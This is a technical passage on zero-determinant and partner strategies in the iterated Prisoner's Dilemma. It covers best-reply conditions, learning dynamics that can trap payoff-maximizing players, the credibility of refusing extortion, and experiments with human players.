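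These two deviations are enough because of the way Y switches between cooperating and defecting. When q1 = 1, Y stops cooperating only after X exploits it. Y stops as often as it starts again, so the long-run shares of CC, CD, DC and DD satisfy

(1 − q2)·v3 = q3·v2 + q4·v4.

X's gain over steady cooperation is s_X − R = (T − R)·v3 − (R − S)·v2 − (R − P)·v4. Multiplying by 1 − q2 and substituting for v3 gives

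(1 − q2)(s_X − R) = [q3(T − R) − (1 − q2)(R − S)]·v2 + [q4(T − R) − (1 − q2)(R − P)]·v4.

If both conditions hold, both brackets are negative, so X earns less than R unless v2 and v4 are zero. If they are, v3 is zero too, every outcome in the long run is mutual cooperation, and Y also earns R. The proof holds for any strategy X uses.

At conventional payoffs, the always-defect condition is q4 < 1 − q2, and the defect-once condition is q3 < 1.5(1 − q2). The strategy (1, 0.5, 1, 0.1) meets the first condition but not the second. Always defecting against it earns X 1.67. X earns 3.2 by defecting once, cooperating until mutual cooperation returns, and then defecting again, because Y retaliates only half the time and for one round. Y averages 2.2.

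If one of the conditions holds with equality, X can earn as much as it would by always cooperating while leaving Y worse off. For example, both sides of the always-defect condition equal 2 for win-stay lose-shift at conventional payoffs. X therefore earned 3 against it by always defecting or by always cooperating, but Y earned 0.5 when X defected and 3 when X cooperated. Akin credits Christian Hilbe with turning the theorem into a practical test for any Y with q1 = 1 and q2 < 1. If Y's strategy fails either condition, even by equality, then always defecting or (0, 1, 1, 1) earns X at least R and leaves Y with less than R.

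### Partners

A strategy that meets both conditions, with q1 = 1 and a cooperative first move, is a partner strategy. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) contrasts partners with "rivals", which never let a co-player earn more than they do. At conventional payoffs, every extortioner is a rival.

Every generous ZD player that opens by cooperating is a partner, because it enforces a line on which X's average payoff never exceeds R and Y gets R whenever X does.

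Other partner strategies can be much harsher. Grim, the strategy (1, 0, 0, 0), cooperates only after mutual cooperation. If X defects once and then cooperates forever, Y defects forever, and at conventional payoffs X then gets 0 per round while Y gets 5. A partner strategy removes X's reason to defect, but it does not limit what Y earns if X defects anyway.

Definitions of a partner differ on whether cooperation must be the only best reply. Glynatsi and colleagues require only that it be a best reply. In the donation game, the partners by their definition that depend only on the co-player's last move are the strategies (1, w, 1, w) with w at most 1 − c/b. With b = 2 and c = 1, the most forgiving of these has w = 0.5. X earns 1 a round against it by always defecting, the same as by cooperating, but Y then loses 0.5 a round. To be sure of the fair split, Y therefore has to forgive slightly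 less often.

Glynatsi and colleagues also found the partners among strategies with longer memories. Suppose Y counts how many of X's last n moves were defections. In the donation game, Y is a partner if it always cooperates when the count is zero, and cooperates with probability at most

1 − (k/n)(c/b)

when the count is k. A defection saves X the cost c. It then stays in Y's memory for n rounds, and in each of them it lowers Y's chance of cooperating by at least c/(nb), which costs X at least c/n. Over n rounds the punishment therefore at least cancels the saving.

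If Y also responds to the order of X's moves, more deviations matter. For n = 2 in the donation game, the only deviations to check are always defecting and alternating between cooperation and defection. For n = 3 there are five, including cycles such as two cooperations followed by two defections. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, fails the check against alternation. An alternating X never triggers a punishment, so with b = 3 and c = 1 it earns 2.5 a round, compared with 2 from steady cooperation, and Y earns 0.5.

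### Class A and the golden ratio

Class A strategies have the form (1, q2, 0, q4), so they always meet the defect-once condition. Y never cooperates right after a round in which it defected and X cooperated, so if X defects once and then returns to cooperating, Y may defect forever. Only the always-defect condition remains to be checked.

At conventional payoffs, the always-defect condition requires q4 < 1 − q2. The upper limit on q4 for an unbending class A strategy is lower than this exactly when

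3(1 − q2)(12 − q2) > 0,

which is true for every q2 below 1. Every class A strategy at conventional payoffs is therefore a partner if it opens by cooperating. An equal split at R is X's best reply among all strategies, a stronger result than the one about extortioners. The PSO Gambler passes easily, since its q4 is 0.121 and the always-defect condition allows anything below 0.478. Always defecting against it earns X 1.81.

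The donation game is less reliable. Let r be b/c, the ratio of benefit to cost. The always-defect condition becomes q4 < (r − 1)(1 − q2), and a class A strategy's limit on q4 is below this bound exactly when

(1 − q2)[r(r − 1) − q2] > 0.

This holds for every q2 below 1 if r(r − 1) is at least 1, that is, if r is at least the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.62. If r is smaller, strategies with q2 between r(r − 1) and 1 can be unbending and still give X a reason to defect.

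Chen and Fu found the golden-ratio threshold for an X whose moves depend only on Y's last move. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* proves this by comparing X's payoff from cooperating with its payoff from always defecting. The threshold also holds when X may use any strategy, by the argument with v2 and v4.

The same factorization works outside the donation game if r is defined as (T − P)/(P − S), the exploiter's gain over mutual defection divided by the victim's loss. Every class A strategy is a partner exactly when r is at least 1.62. At conventional payoffs r is 4, so r(r − 1) is the 12 in the expression above. In the harsh game r is 2/3, and about 40% of the class A region fails the always-defect condition. For example, (1, 0.5, 0, 0.9) is unbending in that game, but X earns 1.29 against it by always defecting and 1 by always cooperating.

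### When always defecting beats the fair split

A donation game with b = 12 and c = 10 has r = 1.2, well below the golden ratio, and payoffs R = 2, S = −10, T = 12 and P = 0. Suppose Y plays (q1, q2, q3, q4) = (1, 0.6, 0, 0.1). Y is unbending, because an unbending strategy with q2 = 0.6 can have q4 up to 0.103. But Y is not a partner, because the always-defect condition requires q4 below 0.08.

| X's strategy | X earns | Y earns |
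|---|---|---|
| Extortioner, χ tends to 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Extortioner, χ = 2 | 1.83 | 0.92 |
| Extortioner, χ = 3 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| Extortioner, χ without limit | 1.76 | 0 |
| Always defect | 2.4 | −2 |

An extortioner cannot do better here than the fair split. But an X that always defects earns 20% more than the fair split, and Y would have been better off never cooperating.

X's gain comes from a cycle of exploitation and punishment. Once X starts defecting, Y keeps cooperating for 2.5 rounds on average, and X scores 10 points more per round than under steady cooperation, or 25 more in all. Mutual defection then lasts 10 rounds, and X scores 2 points fewer per round than under steady cooperation, or 20 fewer in all. X comes out 5 points ahead over 12.5 rounds, or 0.4 a round.

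An extortioner can't get this gain because enforcing its payoff line requires it to cooperate too often. For each round in which it exploits Y, even the most demanding extortioner also has three rounds of mutual cooperation and, on average, a third of a round in which Y exploits it. An X that always defects avoids these extra rounds, which average only 0.8 points because the payoff for being exploited is so low in this game.

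Y can fix the problem by lowering q4 from 0.1 to 0.05. Y is still unbending, and always defecting now earns X 1.33. Lowering q4 reduces what X earns by always defecting against any class A strategy, since it lengthens the punishment without changing how often Y retaliates.

### When cooperating beats the fair split

In class D, the fair split gives each player Y's baseline O. If O = R, Y is a generous ZD player and therefore a partner. If O is below R, the fair split is never X's best reply, because X earns more by cooperating in every round.

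At conventional payoffs, Y's strategy (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1) enforces s_Y − 2 = 2(s_X − 2). If X is an extortioner, its best result against this strategy is the fair split, with 2 for each player. If X instead always cooperates, Y cooperates in seven rounds out of eight, and X averages 2.625 while Y averages 3.25. Both players gain over the fair split, but Y gains twice as much.

No reply earns X more than steady cooperation, because Y's line slopes upward and steady cooperation reaches its top. Full cooperation is the best reply to an extortioner for the same reason.

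The gap appears against every class D strategy with O below R. Such a strategy has q1 below 1, so if X always cooperates, Y sometimes exploits X and is never exploited. Y therefore earns more than X, which on Y's line is possible only if both players earn more than O. X's best reply gives X a smaller share than Y.

At conventional payoffs, an extortioner never earns less than its co-player, so it cannot reach the part of Y's line above the fair split. The fair split is therefore the best point available to it. This limit does not apply to an unrestricted X, so it gives X no reason to stop at the fair split.

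The split can be very uneven when X may use any strategy. A ZD player Y with O = 1.1 and κ = 3 is unbending at conventional payoffs. An extortioner facing Y would do best at an equal split of 1.1 each, but an X free to use any strategy would do best by always cooperating, which earns X 1.96 and Y 3.69. An extortioner with χ = 3 gets only slightly more from a full cooperator, 3.73 to the cooperator's 1.91. A strategy that is unbending against extortioners can therefore take nearly as much from other players as an extortioner would.

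This qualifies the description in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* of unbending players moving a payoff-maximizing X "from extortion to fairness". With b = 4 and c = 1, the values in Chen and Fu's donation-game examples, Y's ZD strategy (0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3) has a fair split of 2.25 each. X's best reply is always to cooperate, but this gives unequal payoffs of 2.6 to X and 3.1 to Y.

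### Class C invites exploitation

Class C strategies cooperate with probability q1 after every outcome except mutual defection. At conventional payoffs, an X that is cooperating steadily against one of them gains 1 + q1 points by defecting once. With probability 1 − q1, the result is mutual defection. X can escape it by cooperating in the next round, losing at most 3·q1 points. The expected loss is therefore at most 3·q1(1 − q1), which never exceeds 0.75, so X always gains more by defecting than it loses.

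Against (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.05), X does best by cooperating only after mutual defection. X then earns 4.20 and Y earns 0.54, whereas if X is an extortioner, both payoffs approach 2.62 as χ tends to 1. An extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection, so it has to wait for Y to cooperate, which takes a long time because q4 is low. That long punishment deters extortioners but not this strategy, because X ends mutual defection at once by cooperating.

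### Partners that are not unbending

A strategy can also be a partner without being unbending. In the donation game, win-stay lose-shift meets the always-defect condition when b > 2c. It is never unbending in this game, because T + S exceeds 2P and an extortioner's payoff against it rises with χ.

With b = 3 and c = 1, an extortioner earns 8χ/(7χ + 5) against win-stay lose-shift. This approaches 0.67 as χ tends to 1 and 1.14 as χ grows without bound, so an X limited to extortionate strategies should make χ as large as it can. If X may use any strategy, it should cooperate from the first round and earn 2.

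The same is true of any partner, however an extortioner's payoff varies with χ. Every extortioner with χ > 1 sometimes defects after mutual cooperation, so it cannot sustain mutual cooperation and earns less than R against a partner. The slope of its payoff shows which extortionate demand is least bad, but not whether extortion is worthwhile.

At conventional payoffs, (1, 0.5, 0, 0.4) is another partner that isn't unbending, because its q4 is above the limit of 0.21. It still meets the always-defect condition, which allows q4 up to 0.5. If Y raises q4 to 0.6, no extortioner can earn more than 3, so the fair split is still the best an extortioner can do. But X can now earn 3.18 by always defecting, which checking every extortioner against Y would not reveal.

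### The exact conditions

Splitting equally at R is X's best reply among all strategies exactly when q1 = 1, both players open by cooperating, and the always-defect and defect-once conditions hold, possibly with equality. If neither condition is an equality, every best reply also gives Y a payoff of R.

X's best reply can also lead to an equal split below R, but only if X exploits Y exactly as often as Y exploits X. Always cooperating doesn't produce an equal split when q1 is below 1, because Y exploits X and X never exploits Y. Tit-for-tat produces one against any co-player. Suppose Y plays (0.95, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1) at conventional payoffs. X earns 2 by always cooperating and 1.8 by always defecting. Tit-for-tat earns both players 2.17, which is more than X can earn with any other reply. Tit-for-tat does best here because X cooperates when Y is likely to cooperate and defects when Y is likely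 to defect.

An equal split is also a best reply to any strategy that is a best reply to itself, since two players who use the same strategy and open the same way earn the same. Lesigang and colleagues found all such strategies among those that react only to the co-player's last move. In the donation game, where Y cooperates with probability u after X cooperates and w after X defects, there are three kinds:

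- partners, with u = 1 and w at most 1 − c/b;
- defectors, with w = 0 and u at most c/b;
- equalizers, with u − w = c/b.

Among strategies of this type, an equal split is a best reply only to partners, defectors and equalizers. Against any other, X does best by always cooperating or always defecting, and one player then earns more. In an equal split, each player earns b − c if X faces a partner and 0 if X faces a defector. Against an equalizer, every reply earns X the same, so X has no reason to prefer the equal split.

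The fair split that an unbending strategy offers to extortioners is therefore X's best reply overall only in some classes:

| Y's class | Is the extortioner's fair split also the best reply among all strategies? |
|---|---|
| A | Yes, if q4(T − R) < (1 − q2)(R − P). Every member qualifies if (T − P)/(P − S) is at least 1.62 |
| B | No. As χ tends to 1 both players earn less than P, and X earns more than P by always defecting |
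| C | No. At conventional payoffs X earns more by exploiting Y |
| D, with O = R | Yes, always |
| D, with O below R | No. X earns more by always cooperating, and Y earns more than X |

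## Will a player who learns by trial reach the fair split?

Against a partner strategy, X does best by cooperating in every round, but an X that doesn't know Y's strategy has to learn this by trial. The usual model of such a player is gradient ascent. X repeatedly makes the small change to its probabilities of cooperating that raises its average payoff fastest, and stops when no small change helps. Because X considers only small changes, it can stop short of the best reply.

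### An extortioner who adjusts only its demand

Chen and Fu began with an X that always plays an extortionate strategy and changes only χ, at a rate proportional to the slope of its payoff:

dχ/dt = τ × ∂s_X/∂χ.

The constant τ is small enough for average payoffs to settle before χ changes much. Against an unbending Y, the slope is negative at every χ above 1, so χ falls to 1 from any starting point.

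χ can fall slowly. Against the generous ZD player with κ = 2 at conventional payoffs, the slope of X's payoff curve is −2/(2χ − 1)², and X needs time [(2χ − 1)³ − 1]/(12τ) to reach χ = 1. With τ = 1, that is about 10 units of time from χ = 3 and about 570 from χ = 10. A very greedy extortioner learns slowly because its payoff curve is nearly flat there. It earns 2.053 at χ = 10 and 2.059 at χ = 9, and since single-round payoffs are 0, 1, 3 or 5, X would need a very long run of play to notice the difference.

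### A learner that may also defect outright

Chen and Fu then let X use any reactive strategy (p1, p2, p1, p2), which cooperates with probability p1 after Y has cooperated and p2 after Y has defected. They used the donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, so R = 3, S = −1, T = 4 and P = 0. Here the extortioners are the reactive strategies with p2 = 0 and p1 between 1/4 and 1, and χ falls towards 1 as p1 rises towards 1. If p2 = 0 and p1 is below 1/4, X cooperates too rarely to be an extortioner, and at p1 = 0 it always defects.

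Suppose Y plays (1, 0.75, 0, 0.3125), which belongs to class A and is a partner if it opens by cooperating. The table shows X's payoff against this strategy and against the same strategy with q4 lowered to 0.2.

| X's p1, with p2 = 0 | X's χ | X earns if q4 = 0.3125 | X earns if q4 = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always defect) | – | 2.222 | 1.778 |
| 1/7 | – | 2.213 | 1.800 |
| 1/4 | No limit | 2.219 | 1.829 |
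| 1/2 | 3.5 | 2.290 | 1.960 |
| 3/4 | 1.63 | 2.493 | 2.253 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If q4 = 0.3125, X's payoff falls as p1 increases to 1/7 and rises after that. A learner with p2 = 0 reaches full cooperation and earns 3 if it starts above 1/7, but if it starts below 1/7 it ends up always defecting and earns 2.22. Every extortioner starts above 1/7, so an X that could adjust only χ never got stuck at always defecting.

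The dip is only 0.009 points deep, but a learner can't cross it by taking only small steps that raise its payoff. It could escape by jumping from p1 = 0 to any value above 8/29 (about 0.28), where its payoff exceeds 2.22. Y loses more than X in this trap. When X always defects, Y cooperates in 56% of rounds and averages −0.56, compared with 3 if X cooperated.

### Why cooperating a little doesn't pay

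To see where the dip comes from, suppose X defects in every round. If Y cooperates in one round instead of defecting, X gets 4 more points in that round, and Y's probability of cooperating in the next round is 0.75 instead of 0.3125. Including the effects on later rounds, X's total expected gain is 4/(1 − (0.75 − 0.3125)), or about 7.11 points.

If X cooperates once, right after exploiting Y, X scores 1 point less in that round. With probability 0.75, Y also cooperates in that round and is then certain to cooperate in the next, instead of doing so 75% of the time. With probability 0.25, Y defects and is then certain to defect in the next round, instead of cooperating 31% of the time. Overall, Y's chance of cooperating in the next round rises by 0.109, which is worth 0.78 points to X, less than the 1 point X gave up.

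X gains more by cooperating right after mutual cooperation. Y is sure to cooperate in that round, and if X does too, Y's chance of cooperating in the following round rises from 0.75 to 1. The increase is worth 1.78 points to X, who also gives up 1 point by cooperating.

A reactive strategy uses the same p1 after mutual cooperation as it does after X exploits Y. When p1 is close to 0, nearly all the decisions that use it come just after X has exploited Y, so raising p1 loses points. As p1 grows, more of these decisions come after mutual cooperation, and above 1/7, raising p1 gains more points than it loses.

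X's payoff never falls and then rises when only one of its four probabilities changes, so the dip appears only because a reactive learner changes two of them together. An X that could set them separately, and never cooperated after being exploited or after mutual defection, would gain by cooperating after exploiting Y if its probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation were already above 8/29. Below 8/29 it could still get stuck, because a player who almost always defects rarely reaches mutual cooperation and so learns little about how to respond to it.

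### Which opponents leave no trap

The same calculation for any class A opponent in the donation game shows when an X that always defects gains by cooperating occasionally. The condition is

b(1 − q2)(q2 − q4) > c(1 − q2 + q4),

or, solved for q4,

q4 < (b·q2 − c)(1 − q2)/[b(1 − q2) + c].

If q4 is at or below this limit, X's payoff never falls as p1 rises. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* concludes that in this case X reaches full cooperation from any starting point. Once p1 is 1, both players cooperate in every round, so p2 is never used and can have any value. If q4 is above the limit, there are two resting points.

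With b = 4 and c = 1, the limit on q4 is highest at q2 = 0.75, where it reaches 0.25. The example above exceeds the limit with q4 = 0.3125, but the version with q4 = 0.2 doesn't. The PSO Gambler is also below the limit, since its q4 is 0.121 and the limit at its q2 is 0.178. Slightly more than half of the class A region has no trap in this game. That share grows with b/c, because this limit and the upper limit on q4 for class A both approach q2.

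To teach X to cooperate, Y should therefore be slow to resume cooperation after mutual defection. This is a stricter requirement than being a partner. At q2 = 0.75 in this game, a class A partner needs only q4 < 0.75, which makes cooperation X's best reply but does not ensure that X learns to cooperate.

Class D opponents have no trap. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* proves that X's payoff against them always rises with p1. It also rises with p2, unless both players always cooperate after the other's cooperation. If Y's baseline is R, X learns to cooperate after cooperation and both players earn R. If the baseline is lower, X moves past the fair split to full cooperation, which is its best reply but gives Y the larger share.

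### Learning against any fixed ZD player

The class D result is a special case of an older and stronger theorem. In *The Robustness of Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Chen and Zinger (2014) set out to prove what Press and Dyson had seen in simulations, that a player who adapts to a fixed extortioner always ends up accepting the extortion. Their theorem covers every ZD player whose line slopes upward, including extortioners, generous players and those in between. The learner can use any memory-one strategy and follow any "adapting path", a smooth path that keeps raising its payoff and doesn't stop while further improvement is possible. If 2P < T + S < 2R, every such path leads to the highest payoffs on the ZD player's line.

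The proof uses the slope of the learner's payoff with respect to each of its four cooperation probabilities. Each slope has the same sign as a product of two factors, and each factor is linear in each of the other three probabilities. Such a factor takes its lowest and highest values where those three probabilities are all 0 or 1, so it is enough to check these eight corners. Neither factor changes sign, and the slopes are never negative. A learner facing one of these ZD players therefore never lowers its payoff by cooperating more. It may not become an unconditional cooperator, but if it still defects, it does so only after outcomes that no longer occur.

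Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2021), in *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, extended the theorem to games where future rounds count for less. At conventional payoffs, their result applies if each round counts for more than half as much as the one before. In these games, the learner also adjusts a fifth probability, that of cooperating in the first round. Raising it can lower the learner's payoff early in learning, but increases the payoff once the other probabilities have risen.

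So the theorem supports both sides of the argument about extortion. A learner facing a fixed extortioner ends up cooperating for the smaller share, while one facing a fixed generous player ends up at R, even if the learner began as an extortioner. Human learners may move in the same direction. In *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) found that people cooperated more over time against both extortionate and generous strategies.

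### Where learners get stuck

The theorem doesn't cover class A, whose members are mostly not ZD strategies. For such opponents, Mirani and McAvoy (2021), in *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games*, found that traps can occur even at conventional payoffs and even when the learner adjusts all four probabilities separately. They ran gradient ascent from 100,000 random starting points against each of two fixed strategies:

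| Fixed strategy | Where the learner ends | Learner earns | Fixed player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.997, 0.005, 0.018, 0.015) | Always defect (about 61% of runs) | 1.06 | 0.99 |
| | Always cooperate | 2.57 | 3.29 |
| (0.860, 0, 0.225, 0.252) | Always defect (about 44% of runs) | 1.81 | 0.80 |
| | Always cooperate | 1.85 | 3.77 |
| | Win-stay lose-shift | 1.87 | 2.83 |

In both cases the worst result for the learner was also the most common one. Against the second strategy, the learner loses at most 0.06 points by stopping at a worse endpoint, but the fixed player's payoff varies by almost 3 points depending on where the learner stops. These examples are extreme, since most of the 1,000 fixed strategies that Mirani and McAvoy sampled at conventional payoffs had only one endpoint.

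They also showed that Chen and Zinger's condition on the payoffs is necessary. In a game with R = 4, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 3, where T + S < 2P, they tested 100 ZD strategies with baseline P. Against each strategy, some learners ended up at mutual defection, about 15% on average.

Mirani and McAvoy replaced gradient ascent with a learner that tries random nearby strategies and keeps any improvement. They widened its search range in stages, which raised the average payoff in only about 49% of cases and lowered it in about 16%.

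Mistakes by the learner worked better. When the learner sometimes made the opposite move to the one it intended, every run ended at the best payoff, though some first spent a long time near a poor one. A player who usually defects but occasionally cooperates by accident will sometimes reach mutual cooperation, and can learn that continuing it raises its payoff. In the class A example, an always-defecting X would slowly become more likely to cooperate after mutual cooperation. Once that probability passed 8/29, cooperating after an exploitation would raise its payoff too. A reactive learner wouldn't benefit in this way, because it uses the same p1 in the more common situation, where cooperating would still lose points. Whether mistakes remove the trap therefore depends on how finely X can distinguish between outcomes.

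### When both players learn

So far Y has stayed fixed. Chen and Fu also let Y learn, with ω as its relative speed:

- dp1/dt = (1 − ω) × ∂s_X/∂p1 and dp2/dt = (1 − ω) × ∂s_X/∂p2;
- dq2/dt = ω × ∂s_Y/∂q2 and dq4/dt = ω × ∂s_Y/∂q4.

Y starts in class A and keeps q1 = 1 and q3 = 0. It adjusts only its probabilities of cooperating after being exploited (q2) and after mutual defection (q4). As ω approaches 0, Y is fixed and the results above apply. As ω approaches 1, X is fixed and Y adapts to it, as in Press and Dyson's simulations.

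Between these limits, Chen and Fu describe an arms race in which the faster learner gains at once but may lose influence later. Chen and Zinger's theorem helps explain why. Suppose X is an extortioner with p1 = 1/2, so χ = 3.5. Y gains by raising q2 and q4, and if it learns much faster than X, it soon cooperates in every round. Y then earns 1 and X earns 3.5, more than the 3 it would get from a fair split. X now gains by lowering p1 further, although it would not have gained from this against the original Y. At p1 = 1/4, Y earns 0 by cooperating, and below that it starts to cooperate less.

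A slow Y gives X time to reach p1 = 1 first. Both players then earn 3 whatever the values of p2, q2 and q4, so neither has a reason to change. Chen and Fu report that even a fast-learning Y can bring about fairness and cooperation if it keeps some of its unbending character. How much it needs to keep can be worked out for an X with p2 = 0 and p1 close to 1. With b = 4 and c = 1, such an X still gains by raising p1 as long as

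1 − q2 > q4/(3 + 4·q4).

Even a Y that always cooperates after mutual defection meets this condition if q2 is below 6/7. Y can therefore be much more lenient than class A allows once X is nearly cooperative, but not while X still makes large demands.

Y's learning can also free an X that is stuck at always defecting. Against such an X, Y earns −q4/(1 − q2 + q4), so it gains by lowering both q2 and q4. Starting from (1, 0.75, 0, 0.3125), Y soon reaches q2 = 0.68 and q4 = 0.24, where X is no longer stuck because it gains by cooperating occasionally. If Y learns slowly enough, X then climbs to full cooperation. If Y learns much faster than X, q4 drops to 0 before X has changed much, and both players defect forever.

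## Why should the unbending player hold firm, and do people do so?

An unbending Y gives X a reason to be fair only as long as Y keeps to its strategy, and Y scores less by doing so than by giving in. Suppose X is an extortioner with χ = 2 at conventional payoffs. Y earns 2.25 a round if it gives in and always cooperates, but 1.50 if it plays the PSO Gambler. X earns 3.50 in the first case and 1.99 in the second. If Y expected X never to change, it would therefore give in.

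### The price of refusing

When Y refuses to give in, X loses more than Y does. X's surplus over P is χ times Y's, so X loses χ points for every point Y gives up. In this example, Y gives up 0.75 points a round and X loses 1.51. If X then drops its demand, both earn 3 a round, which is 0.75 more than Y would get by giving in. Y therefore earns more in total by refusing if X concedes before the game is half over.

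The break-even point depends on how much X demands. The table assumes that X moves straight from its original demand to full cooperation.

| χ | Y earns by giving in | Y earns as the PSO Gambler | Refusing costs Y | Refusing costs X | Y gains if X concedes within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.54 | 1.76 | 0.78 | 1.17 | 37% of the game |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.51 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.91 | 1.30 | 0.61 | 1.82 | 64% |
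| 10 | 1.31 | 1.08 | 0.23 | 2.29 | 88% |

Y loses little by resisting a greedy extortioner, because giving in would earn Y little. Resisting a mild one is harder because Y loses more. Compared with giving in at χ = 1.5, refusing loses Y 0.78 points a round, and Y would gain only 0.46 points a round if the extortioner backed down.

Y can also refuse extortion more gently or more harshly. When X extorts with χ = 2, a generous ZD player with κ = 2 gives up 0.58 points a round, but X gains only 0.67 by becoming fair. Tit-for-tat gives up 1.25, and X gains 2 by becoming fair.

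### When both players are committed

Two fixed extortioners both end up getting P, because neither cooperates again after a round of mutual defection. If both play (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0), which has χ = 2, they reach mutual defection on average about ten rounds after a round of mutual cooperation.

Either player could end the deadlock by always cooperating. That player would then earn 2.25 instead of 1, but the other would earn 3.50, so each would prefer the other to give in. The table gives the payoffs, X's first, for three strategies that each player might commit to.

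| | Y always cooperates | Y plays the PSO Gambler | Y extorts with factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X always cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 2.25, 3.50 |
| X plays the PSO Gambler | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1.50, 1.99 |
| X extorts with χ = 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 1.99, 1.50 | 1, 1 |

If X commits to extortion and Y then chooses from the table, Y does best to cooperate. If Y commits to the PSO Gambler and X then chooses, X does best to accept a payoff of 3, either by always cooperating or by playing the PSO Gambler too. At the extortionate result, neither player gains by switching to another strategy in the table. The same is true of the fair result if both play the PSO Gambler. If X always cooperates instead, Y could switch to extortion and earn 3.50.

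The extortionate result is more fragile, however, if X may use strategies outside the table. Once Y always cooperates, X could earn 5 by always defecting, so X has a reason to abandon its extortionate strategy. Two PSO Gamblers who open by cooperating have no such reason to switch, because no strategy earns more than 3 against either of them. Extortion therefore requires X to commit as well, by cooperating often enough to make giving in worthwhile for Y even when X could earn more by defecting.

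### The Ultimatum Game, in both directions

Press and Dyson compared extortion to the Ultimatum Game when Y has a "theory of mind", meaning that Y thinks X might change strategy in response to Y's behavior. X proposes a split by choosing χ, and Y accepts by cooperating or rejects by defecting. If X sees signs of rejection, it can lower χ, perhaps all the way to 1. But if X has fixed its strategy and stopped paying attention, Y achieves nothing by resisting.

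A player can reject an offer without any theory of mind. Shulman observed that tit-for-tat does so automatically, since it ends up in mutual defection with an extortioner and forgives as soon as the other player becomes fairer. He also suggested that a player who refuses for a while and then reconsiders can be described as having a single strategy with a very long memory. By Press and Dyson's theorem, such a memory gains Y nothing against an X that never changes its strategy. It can help only if X is also responding to more than the last round.

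Chen and Fu reversed the comparison. Once Y has committed to an unbending strategy, X must respond, either by demanding an unfair share, which hurts both players, or by accepting an equal split. The proposer is therefore whichever player commits first, who need not be the extortioner.

Rejection also does less damage than in the standard Ultimatum Game, where it leaves both players with nothing. At χ = 2, giving in would earn Y a surplus of 1.25 over P, and the PSO Gambler keeps 0.50 of it. Only a refusal like tit-for-tat's wipes out the whole surplus.

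In an exchange with Dyson on Edge, Press described another option for two players who both know about ZD strategies. Each plays an equalizer that sets the other's average score at R. Neither can raise its own score by cheating, because the other player controls that score. If one player's score drops, that player may lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time, then restore it. Press called this an enforceable treaty and contrasted it with two tit-for-tat players, who may settle on any shared score. But an equalizer alone doesn't punish cheating, so the treaty depends on both players being willing to retaliate.

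### When is a refusal credible?

Game theorists call a threat credible if the player would still want to carry it out when the time came. Y's threat to hold firm often fails this test, because Y would earn more by giving in if X is fixed. An X that knows this may wait for Y to give in. One way for Y to make the threat credible is to be unable to change its strategy.

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, analyzed a repeated game in which one player can use any strategy and the other can use only connected finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that chooses each move according to its current state. It is connected if it can get from any state to any other. Tit-for-tat is connected, with one state for cooperating and one for defecting. Grim isn't, because it never leaves its defecting state.

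Gilboa and Samet showed that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other whichever connected automaton it faces. This is plausible because no move does permanent harm against a connected automaton, so the unlimited player can experiment until it knows how the automaton works and then play the best reply. In some games, the limited player can exploit this predictability and "blackmail" the stronger player by choosing an automaton to which the best reply favors the limited player, hence the paper's subtitle, "The Tyranny of the Weak".

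The advantage of being unable to adjust depends on the players having something to gain together. In a repeated zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Gilboa and Samet found that the unlimited player can hold the limited one to the payoff it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so a player who cannot adjust can leave the adjusting to the other. This works for a fixed extortioner as well as for a fixed unbending player.

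A player who is able to change can instead rely on its reputation. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, tested this with a trust game, in which only Player 2 is tempted to defect against a cooperator. Player 1 does best to cooperate if it expects Player 2 to cooperate more than a quarter of the time, so Player 2 could try to extort by cooperating in, say, half of all rounds.

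This works only if Player 1 can see how often Player 2 cooperates. If Player 1 knows only Player 2's last move, it can't distinguish someone who cooperates half the time from someone who has just stopped cooperating, so Player 2 has no reason to keep cooperating half the time. D'Arcangelo and colleagues proved that no equilibrium then gives Player 2 more than the mutual-cooperation payoff. If Player 1 can see the frequency, it can refuse anyone who falls below a certain rate, and extortion can be an equilibrium.

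In the experiment, people kept the same role throughout but met a randomly chosen partner in every round. Some Player 1s saw their partner's last move, and others saw how often the partner had cooperated so far. No Player 2 averaged more than the mutual-cooperation payoff when Player 1 saw only their last move. When Player 1 saw the frequency, 10 of 29 did so in round-by-round play, and 17 of 29 did so in a version where people submitted their strategies in advance.

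The people they extorted had little reason to hold firm. Anyone who refused would have borne the loss, while the benefit would have gone to strangers who met the same Player 2 later. Y has more reason to hold firm in a long game with a single X, because it receives the benefit of its own refusal. A visible record could also help Y, since an X that could see Y had never given in would have less reason to wait.

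### People against fixed programs

People often refuse extortion even without planning to. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students in Germany each played 60 rounds against one of four ZD programs. The payoffs were the conventional ones in units of 10 cents, so mutual cooperation paid 30 cents each. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they were playing a program.

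| Program | Students | Program earned per round | Program would earn from a full cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionate, factor 3 | 16 | 19.2 cents | 37.3 cents |
| Extortionate, factor 1.5 | 14 | 20.8 cents | 33.1 cents |
| Generous, factor 1.5 | 14 | 23.5 cents | 30 cents |
| Generous, factor 3 | 16 | 23.7 cents | 30 cents |

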